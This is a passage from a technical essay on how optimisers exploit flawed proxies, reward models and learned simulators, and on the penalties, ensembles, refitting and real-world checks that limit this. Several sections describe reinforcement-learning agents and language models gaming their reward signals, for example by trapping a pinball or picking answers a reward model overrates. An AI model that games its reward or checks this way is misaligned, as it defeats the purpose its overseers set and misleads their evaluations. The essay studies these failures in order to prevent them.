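The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the hidden part is never positive. If ordinary actions have large hidden benefits that offset large hidden harms, a quantiliser can multiply the harms without keeping the benefits, and only pure imitation has a guarantee. In *when to use quantilization*, a post that sets out the same theory, Carey regards a model that allows such hidden benefits as the right one for a fully general, autonomous task.

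Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If a quantiliser with q = 0.01 makes three separate decisions, it can make a particular combination of actions a million times as likely, which is dangerous if the combination does harm that no single action would. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that costs are independent across decisions.

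*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to situations in which some observed rewards are false. Suppose an agent can settle in any of 100 states with an observed reward of at least 0.9, but the true reward in five of them is zero. Choosing among the states at random gives an average true reward of at least 0.855, whereas a maximiser may settle in one of the five and get nothing. The guarantee is weaker if the agent has to keep travelling between rewarding states.

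Carey tested quantilisers on three tasks with deliberately poor proxies. One proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for finishing quickly, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third task was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball, a tactic the true reward penalised. Reinforcement learning exploited all three proxies, and quantilisers that imitated only the best-scoring demonstrations got higher true rewards.

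Quantilisers compared less well with plain imitation. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. A shortage of examples may partly explain the pinball result, since 1% of the 380 demonstrations is about four games.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

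Limiting how far each action departs from the original policy's can fail over a long task. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that saves money by giving slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the original, but the patient's glucose can eventually move far outside the healthy range. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore penalise changes in how often a policy visits each state, or takes each action there.

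"Correlated Proxies" defines a proxy as *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a *base policy* visits. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times in ordinary traffic. But an optimiser that controls some of the cars can raise the average speed by using them to block motorway on-ramps, which leaves the cars behind them stuck.

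Let p(s, a) be the base policy's share of visits to a state and action, and p′(s, a) the new policy's share. The penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = Σ p′(s, a)² / p(s, a) − 1

To see why this helps, rescale the true reward T and the proxy P so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy can then be written as

P = rT + √(1 − r²) × E

where the error E also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is uncorrelated with T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average of E by at most √χ². Therefore

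gain in T ≥ (gain in P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If r is 0.8, χ² is 4 and the new policy raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations, then the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9 instead, the lower limit is −0.375, so the new policy might be worse than the base policy. The theorem requires that the new policy visit only states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits.

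KL divergence averages the logarithms of probability ratios, whereas χ² divergence averages the ratios themselves, so rare hacks increase χ² much more. The earlier policy, which exceeded a reward of one million once in 100,000 outputs, had a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but its χ² divergence would be about 100 million.

In practice, nobody can count visits to every state, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the penalty. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better). Both penalties use χ².

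| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did much worse than the base policy on every task. Penalising actions prevented most of the damage but gave no improvement in pandemic response or glucose control. Penalising visits improved on the base policy on every task, but the results depended on how visits were defined. A version that counted only states scored just −2.18 on traffic.

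These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires the correlation r.

Their fifth experiment trained a language model that gives a single answer to each prompt, so penalties on actions and on visits are equivalent. The gold score was 16.37 for the base model, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The KL penalty's large advantage over no penalty doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the unpenalised run was scored at its end rather than at its best point.

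### Sampling more without trusting the score more

In best-of-n sampling, a larger n finds more good answers but also more answers that the reward model overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's ordinary answers. Since best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, the mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most nε², and the average error is at most √n × ε. Missing good answers adds a loss of roughly 1/n. At the best n, the upper bound on the total loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

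Their alternative gives each answer y the probability

π₀(y) × max(0, r(y) − λ) / β

Here π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward model's score and β is the degree of caution. The program sets λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. This rule maximises the expected score minus a χ² penalty, and a larger sample only makes the approximation more accurate.

For instance, suppose 90% of answers are useless and score 0, 9.9% are good and score 0.5, and 0.1% are bogus and score 1. Best-of-n is most likely to pick a good answer at n = 45, where it does so 95% of the time. At n = 1,000, it does so only 37% of the time. With β = 0.05, Huang and colleagues' rule picks a good answer 98% of the time, however many answers it samples, but with β = 0.0005 it picks only bogus ones, so someone still has to choose β sensibly.

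On school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, but accuracy under the new rule did not fall. The theorem guarantees only that performance stays above a fixed floor, so performance that starts above that floor could still decline somewhat.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses gentler rules for selecting an answer. One picks randomly among n answers, favouring those with higher scores, and another varies the number of answers at random. In a toy example with a known true reward, both could stop exactly where further optimisation starts to do harm. Finding that point in a real system would again require some information about the true reward.

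### Subtracting uncertainty

Restrictions based on a trusted policy treat every departure from it as suspect. *Pessimism* instead penalises departures in proportion to how uncertain the proxy is about them. *MOPO* (2020), a method for training policies in learned simulators, replaces each reward with

r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

where u estimates the simulator's uncertainty. Let U(π) be a policy's expected total uncertainty. If its simulated value J_sim(π) is always within λU(π) of its true value J(π), then the policy π* with the highest penalised value satisfies, for any other policy π,

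J(π*) ≥ J_sim(π*) − λU(π*) ≥ J_sim(π) − λU(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the simulator is reliable, but the result implies little about excellent policies that go elsewhere.

*MOReL* (2020) draws a sharp boundary between known and unknown pairs of states and actions. It trains several simulators and labels a pair unknown if the simulators' predictions differ by more than a threshold, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. An imagined episode that reaches an unknown pair ends there with a large penalty. A policy therefore can't profit from simulator errors on unknown pairs, but it can still exploit errors on known ones.

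*Conservative objective models* are surrogates trained to score unfamiliar designs pessimistically. During training, the program runs gradient ascent from known designs and lowers the surrogate's scores for the designs it reaches, while keeping the known designs' scores accurate. A pessimistic surrogate of this kind did well on Design-Bench's Ant task, but the training also lowers the scores of unfamiliar designs that are actually good.

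### When all the models make the same mistake

MOPO's guarantee depends on u being large wherever the simulator is badly wrong. To estimate u, developers usually train several models on the same data and measure how much the models disagree. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this disagreement measures what the models don't know because of limited data.

It doesn't measure an error they share. Five route planners that all ignore turns would agree that route C takes 26 minutes, although it takes 48. In general, suppose model i gives the score

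true score + b + eᵢ

where b is an error common to all the models and eᵢ is its own. Comparing the models reveals how much the eᵢ vary, but b cancels out. Averaging more models shrinks only the eᵢ, and taking the lowest score doesn't remove b either. A search that avoids disagreement may even end up favouring shared errors, because those are the ones it can still exploit.

The models often make the same errors because they share training data, a design or, as in the poorly calibrated ANYmal simulator, most of their parameters. The penalty can still be useful, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies for real robots.

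Ensembles of reward models can also reduce over-optimisation. In 2023, Thomas Coste and his colleagues found that scoring each answer by the lowest score any member gave, or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement, greatly reduced over-optimisation as measured by a gold model. Jacob Eisenstein and his colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. Ensembles did better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

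*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises unfamiliar answers without an ensemble. One network learns to predict another's output on familiar answers, and a large prediction error marks an answer as unfamiliar. In tests with up to 512 answers per prompt, combining this measure with the reward score worked better than using either alone for most sample sizes. But the penalty can't catch errors in how the reward model scores ordinary answers, such as a preference for those that are slightly too long.

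### Short rollouts

Designers can also limit how long a simulator runs without correction. In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues proposed MBPO, which starts each rollout from a recorded real state and runs it for only a few steps. The policy can still learn about late stages of a task, because some recorded states come from those stages. In the earlier cart example, the simulator that was 2.6 metres out after 100 steps would be only 5.5 millimetres out after five. MOPO is in effect one round of MBPO on fixed data, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out.

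A planner can also reduce the discount factor, so that distant rewards count for less. Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that this can improve real performance when the simulator is built from limited data. Fewer policies can be optimal when the discount factor is lower, so the planner has less opportunity to fit the simulator's errors.

If the simulator is exact and each reward lies between 0 and 1, shortening the effective horizon from h to h′ reduces true value by at most h − h′. This bound is small only when h′ is close to h. Short horizons therefore suit tasks in which early rewards predict later ones well. In the robot-arm experiments, by contrast, the planner often failed when its horizon was too short.

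### Avoiding transitions known to be wrong

A robot that can act in the real world while it plans can find the simulator's errors as it goes and plan around them. Vemula's *Inaccurate Models and How to Use Them* presents a planner called CMAX that does this. It plans a path in the simulator, takes one step in the real world and compares the result with the prediction. If they differ, it gives that action in that state a very high cost and plans again, without changing the simulator's predictions.

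CMAX is guaranteed to reach the goal if the robot always has a path there that avoids every transition known to be wrong. Because the number of transitions is finite, the robot eventually stops discovering errors. From then on, every step goes as predicted and the plan leads to the goal. The guarantee also assumes that no mistake is irreversible, so it does not apply to a robot that could fall off a cliff.

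In one test, a robot arm had to move a heavy object that its simulator treated as light. The arm repeated the task 20 times and kept a record of the errors it found.

| Method | Success on attempt 1 | Attempt 5 | Attempt 20 | Average steps on attempt 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMAX | 100% | 60% | 20% | 15.0 |
| CMAX++ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.8 |
| Correcting the simulator from nearby examples | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.4 |

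CMAX probably became worse because it ruled out more transitions on each attempt until few usable paths remained. CMAX++ records how long a route through a mispredicted transition really takes, and uses the transition when that route is still the best option. It eventually finds the best path, provided the simulator never makes the task look harder than it is. Otherwise, the robot might never try a good route that the simulator wrongly predicts to be slow. Correcting the simulator also worked every time, but took 40.6 steps on the first attempt, compared with about 17 for CMAX++.

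### The improvements that restraint gives up

All these methods can also stop the search from reaching real improvements. In the fertiliser trial, the farmer tested doses up to 1 unit, but the best dose was 2. If she subtracts λ sacks from the predicted yield for each unit of dose beyond 1, the penalised prediction is highest at a dose of (12.5 − λ)/3, or at 1 if that is larger.

| Penalty λ | Recommended dose | True yield |
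|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.17 | 17.7 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 49 |
| 6.5 | 2 | 56 |
| 9.5 or more | 1 | 51 |

A strong penalty keeps her at the highest tested dose, and a weak one leaves her worse off than if she had stayed there. She can't tell from her existing trials that 6.5 is right.

Too much caution can even prevent an optimiser from matching good performance already present in its data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often seems unable to match expert performance when the data include it, although well-calibrated uncertainty and a well-chosen λ should in theory allow only improvements.

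The loss also depends on how good the base policy is. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, training on the true reward shows roughly how much improvement was possible. Training with the penalty on visits achieved 84% of that improvement in traffic and 86% in glucose control, but only 11% in pandemic response. The base policy for pandemic response was much worse than the policy trained on the true reward, so staying close to the base policy ruled out most of the improvement.

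## Improving the simulator or score and checking against the real system

The farmer could not tell from her existing trials how strong a penalty to use, but one more harvest at a higher dose would have shown her where the curve was wrong. Designers can improve a proxy with new data and test its recommendations before relying on them. Real trials are expensive, so designers have to choose which ones to run.

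### Varying what the simulator may have wrong

Designers sometimes know which parts of a simulator are doubtful without knowing the correct values. In *domain randomisation*, they train the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with random values for the doubtful parts. Suppose a simulated robot scores 40 points for walking normally, while a trick that exploits the contact rules scores 100 where it works and nothing elsewhere. In a single faulty simulator where the trick works, training favours the trick. If the trick needs a particular amount of friction and so works in only a tenth of the random versions, it averages 10 points, and training favours normal walking instead.

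The noise that Jakobi and colleagues added to their simulation in 1995 was an early form of this. Jakobi later built deliberately crude simulations on the same principle, randomly varying the features that had no real counterpart so that evolution could not rely on them. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. Real camera images were in effect one more variation, and the network worked on them too.

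The designer has to vary the part of the simulator that is wrong. Suppose the route planner's programmer knows that turns take time but not how much, and draws the delay per turn at random between 0 and 1 minute. The average simulated times become 32.5, 34 and 37 minutes, so the planner correctly recommends A, even though the true delay of 1 minute is at the edge of the range. If the programmer instead varies the driving speeds and still ignores turns, the averages stay at 30, 28 and 26 minutes and the planner still recommends C. More random versions would not help, because they would all leave out the turn delay.

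Varying too much has a cost as well. A robot that has to cope with simulated ice will probably walk too cautiously on carpet.

### Fitting the simulator to the policies that will use it

With randomisation, the designer has to guess where the simulator is wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose searching for the policy whose value the simulator misjudges most, and fitting the simulator to make that worst error small:

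min over simulators M̂ of max over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

V_π(M) is the value of policy π in the real system, and V_π(M̂) is its value in the simulator. As with any proxy, if the two values are close for every policy, the policy that looks best in the simulator will do nearly as well in the real system as the best policy available.

This objective ignores errors that don't affect any policy's value. In an example from the paper, a television shows static in the background. A simulator fitted to predict everything may use much of its capacity on the static, but a simulator that omits the static still gives every policy the correct value.

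Searching all policies for the worst gap is impractical, so Dann and colleagues replace it with an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The robot acts in the real system, and its reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error there. They measure this error by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the predicted outcomes to match the real ones. Let E* be the largest total discounted error that any policy can collect, and let L be the most that simulated value can change per unit of distance. Then

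worst gap ≤ γ × L × E*

At each step a policy takes in the real system, the proof compares the simulated value of the states the policy reaches with that of the states the simulator predicted. The difference is at most L times the prediction error, and adding up the steps gives the bound. If the error is never more than 1 cm, L is 5 points per metre and γ is 0.9, then E* is at most 0.1 metres and the gap is at most 0.45 points.

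The paper treats finding the policy with the most prediction error as equivalent to finding the policy whose value is most misjudged, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so the two policies can differ. For example, a simulator that leaves out a television showing static still gives every policy the correct value, but a robot rewarded for prediction error would gain by watching the static.

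A critic network learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and a second policy seeks out situations where the critic finds large differences. The simulator then trains on the real data from those situations, and the cycle repeats.

Dann and colleagues tested this on small tasks in which a second simulator stood in for the real system. In five of them, the initial data contained few examples of sensitive situations such as ground contact. In those situations, a standard fit's prediction error was 1.55 to 2.20 times the new method's. On the pendulum task, the new method's error was less than half the standard fit's in the sensitive region but higher on average (0.076 compared with 0.055). The standard fit used only the initial data, so some of the new method's gain may come from its extra data.

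In a second, fairer experiment, each method had a million steps in the "real" environment, and the baseline collected its data by pursuing reward. A new policy was then trained entirely inside each finished simulator. Policies trained in the new method's simulator came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, which included balancing a pole and moving a simple arm, while those trained in the baseline's simulator failed on three. A physical robot running at 50 steps per second would need more than five hours to take a million steps, and it would spend much of that time in situations chosen because the simulator models them poorly.

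### Training the simulator and policy towards one goal

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the simulator and the policy towards the same objective. A classifier estimates the ratio p/q for each simulated transition, where p is its real probability and q its probability in the simulator. The policy's reward for a step is roughly log r + log(p/q), where r is the original reward. If the simulator produces a transition twice as often as it really happens, the reward for that step falls by log 2. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for any simulator and policy, the full version of this score never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's true expected return.

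In a simplified one-step example, a policy earns 1 or 3 with equal probability in the real system, so its true average is 2. The guaranteed value is the penalised score converted back from a logarithm.

| Simulated chance of earning 3 | Average in the simulator | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.73 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 2.00 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 1.73 |

Because the accurate simulator doesn't give the best guarantee, training on this objective makes the simulator somewhat optimistic, and the penalty corrects for this. Such a simulator can help improve the policy trained with it, but it would be a poor choice for forecasting or for testing other policies.

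The guarantee also requires a perfect classifier. A real classifier learns from recorded transitions and can misjudge unfamiliar ones, so a policy could exploit it like any other fitted score. The deep-learning version, which is only loosely based on the theorem, performed about as well as earlier methods and better on some tasks where exploration was hard.

### Refitting on data from the current policy

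A simpler remedy is to run the improved policy in the real system, record what happens and refit the simulator. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, do this for robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. Their simulator generates video of what the robot's camera would show next. For each group of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that stands in for the real system, they follow these steps:

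1. Record 1,500 attempts by the original policy and fit the video simulator to them.
2. Train the policy in the simulator, starting some rollouts near the points where it tends to fail.
3. Record 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and refine the simulator with them.
4. Continue training the policy in the refined simulator.

Before the refit, the policy's success rate could keep rising in the simulator while lagging in the benchmark. Afterwards the two rates agreed better. To test whether the new data helped only by adding more examples, Jiang and colleagues varied the source of the data on two groups of tasks.

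| Data for the simulator | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|
| No simulator training (original policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy and 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

The source of the data mattered more than the amount. A thousand more attempts by the original policy added 1.7 percentage points, while a thousand by the improved policy added 6.7.

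The method also helped on physical robots. Average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one robot arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on another. An earlier method with a fixed simulator reached 64.5% and 18.9%. Each average covers only 90 trials, so the difference between the two methods on the second arm could be due to chance.

*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) uses a similar cycle with a simulator that predicts both the next images and whether the task has succeeded. After two rounds, real success rates improved by 36.7% and 26.6% on two tasks. These gains include the effect of ordinary training in the simulator, so they don't show how much the refitting contributed.

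Each refit corrects errors in situations that the latest policy reaches. The next policy may find other errors, just as new adversaries found other weaknesses in KataGo, so one successful refit doesn't make the simulator safe for unlimited further training.

### When ordinary data cannot reveal the error

Refitting on the current policy's data can also miss an opportunity indefinitely. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells everything it orders. Its records show that the stock sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. If demand has grown since the shop fitted its simulator, refitting on these records may never correct it.

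The loss from never trying a better option can grow with the square of time. Suppose a larger order is at first no better than a shop's usual one, but its advantage grows by £1 a day. A shop that never tries the larger order loses £465 over 30 days and £1,830 over 60.

Parikh and colleagues compare changing every shop's orders with running a randomised experiment on a sample of shops for a fixed period. In a hypothetical chain of 100 shops, a larger order loses £10 per shop per day if demand hasn't changed. Trying it in every shop for two weeks would risk £14,000, while trying it in five would risk £700. If demand has grown and the larger order gains £10 per shop per day, the chain earns an extra £100,000 over the next 100 days. The smaller test is worth running if the chance of such growth is above about 0.7%, provided that five shops are enough to detect it.

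If the retailer's simulator was correct when fitted and the system hasn't changed since, collecting more data, even through experiments, can't improve on the policy the simulator recommends. If the system has changed but has now stopped changing, refitting on ordinary data is enough, as long as the retailer can identify the new best action from those data. Experiments can help if the retailer can't identify it that way, or if the system keeps changing faster than the refits can follow.

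In a simulation of vending machines, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few per cent when stocking mistakes were cheap. When mistakes were expensive, refitting on ordinary sales did best if demand had shifted at only a few machines and the shift favoured orders the policy wasn't placing. If demand had shifted at many machines, experiments did best in most cases.

The paper also proposes a budget for the loss that experiments may cause. But the operator calculates this loss with the current simulator, so a faulty simulator can lead the operator to underestimate the loss and exceed the budget.

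### Trust regions

Engineers who design with surrogates have long let real evaluations decide how far the next search may go. Alexandrov, in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO*, notes that an improvement in a cheaper model doesn't guarantee one in the accurate model. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, published in 1998, therefore limit each search to a *trust region* around the current design. After each search, the program evaluates the recommended design properly and calculates

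ρ = actual improvement / predicted improvement

In a typical version, the program doubles the region's radius if ρ is above 0.75 and halves it if ρ is below 0.25. It moves to the new design only if the true score has improved enough.

The farmer can apply this to her fertiliser trials, starting from a dose of 1 and allowing a change of up to 2. After the first attempt, she draws a new curve through her harvests at 0.5, 1 and 3.

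| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Current dose and yield | 1, with 51.0 sacks | 1, with 51.0 sacks |
| Largest change allowed | 2 | 1 |
| Recommended dose | 3 | 1.89 |
| Predicted gain | 13.0 | 3.6 |
| Actual gain | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| ρ | −0.15 | 1.39 |
| Response | Stay at 1 and halve the region | Move to 1.89 and double the region |

Two more trials raise her yield from 51 sacks to 55.9, close to the best possible yield of 56. The first trial failed, but she used its high-dose harvest to correct the curve.

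Alexandrov and colleagues prove that, from any starting design, their method converges to a local optimum, or at least to a point where the true score is level. The proof requires the surrogate to match the true score and its slope at the current design. A step chosen using the surrogate then also improves the true score if it is small enough, so shrinking the region eventually leads to an improvement. The method may still miss a better design elsewhere. It also needs accurate evaluations, because ρ is unreliable if random variation in the harvest is larger than the gain.

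### Does the simulator rank policies correctly?

Average error is a poor guide to whether an existing simulator can be trusted, just as it is for surrogates. Researchers therefore also test whether the simulator ranks policies correctly.

*WorldGym* (2025) tests robot policies in a learned video simulator. The policy chooses actions based on the generated images, and a vision-language model judges whether the task succeeded. Researchers then compare the simulated success rates with those on a real robot. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) made this comparison for three policies on 17 tasks, calculating correlations across the tasks for each policy and across all 51 policy-task pairs. Both correlations can be high merely because harder tasks have lower success rates in both the simulator and reality. Testing whether the simulator can show which policy is better requires comparing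 policies on the same task.

A simulator's correct ranking of existing policies is also limited evidence that it will accurately score policies trained in it. In *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tests optimisation directly by training a policy in each learned simulator and scoring that policy in the environment the simulator imitates.

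### Does it reproduce failures?

A simulator that predicts success rates fairly well may still misrepresent how policies fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned video simulators on 20 two-armed tasks, using five policies and 50 attempts per policy on each task. It used a conventional simulator in place of the real system.

The best of the seven had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference success rates across policies on the same task. Its correlation fell to 0.05 when Zhang and colleagues compared how often each policy failed at each stage, such as grasping or placing. Repeating the runs in the reference environment gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, so random variation can't explain the poor result.

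They also looked for small changes to a scene that turn success into failure. One policy always succeeded with a bottle at −60° and never at −80°. Four of the seven simulators predicted that success would increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the simulators' predictions understated the change.

These errors matter for optimisation because training in such a simulator does little to teach a policy to avoid the dangerous scenes. The ANYmal simulators had a more extreme form of this weakness, since they hardly ever predicted a fall.

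Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of neighbouring scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points over ten attempts per scene. Two scenes that both had a true success rate of 50% would differ by that much 26% of the time by chance. The researchers therefore fixed the list of pairs and measured the reference success rates again with new random seeds.

### When a check becomes another proxy

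Any check used to choose between strategies is subject to the same selection effect. Suppose a team trains 100 policies, each with a true success rate of 50%, and gives each one 20 trials on the real robot. On average, the best policy will succeed in about 77% of its trials. The trials are real and unbiased, but the team has optimised a noisy proxy by using them to choose the winner. In fresh trials, the winner would succeed about 50% of the time.

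Teams can reuse a check without noticing, by consulting it to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep or which simulator to refit. Each decision favours strategies that happen to do well on the check, and can also favour strategies that exploit a consistent flaw in it. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains robot policies in a learned simulator, scores each attempt in WorldGym by a majority vote of five judgements from a vision-language model. The vote reduces random mistakes but not mistakes the model makes every time. The project also tests its policies on physical robot arms, which can expose errors that the learned simulators share.

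A team can limit the damage from exploited scoring errors by keeping one scorer out of training and selection. This works best when that scorer uses different data and a different design, so that it shares few errors with the scorers used in training. The safest final check is a set of fresh real trials, run after the team has settled on a strategy. If the strategy fails and the team revises it, those trials have become part of the selection, and the next version needs new ones.

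When new trials are too expensive, the team can limit what it learns from the old ones. Suppose it has 400 test scenarios and sees only "pass" or "fail" for each strategy it submits. After ten results, it can arrive at no more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different final strategies, so the final score can't be more inflated than if the team had tested all 1,024 and picked the highest scorer. For success rates near 50%, that inflation would be about 8 percentage points on average. If the team saw exact scores instead, it could tune its strategies to the test scenarios much more closely.

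Fresh trials remove the selection effect, but they can miss rare failures, which an opponent may seek out. A strategy that completes 100 trials without failing could have a true failure rate as high as 3%.
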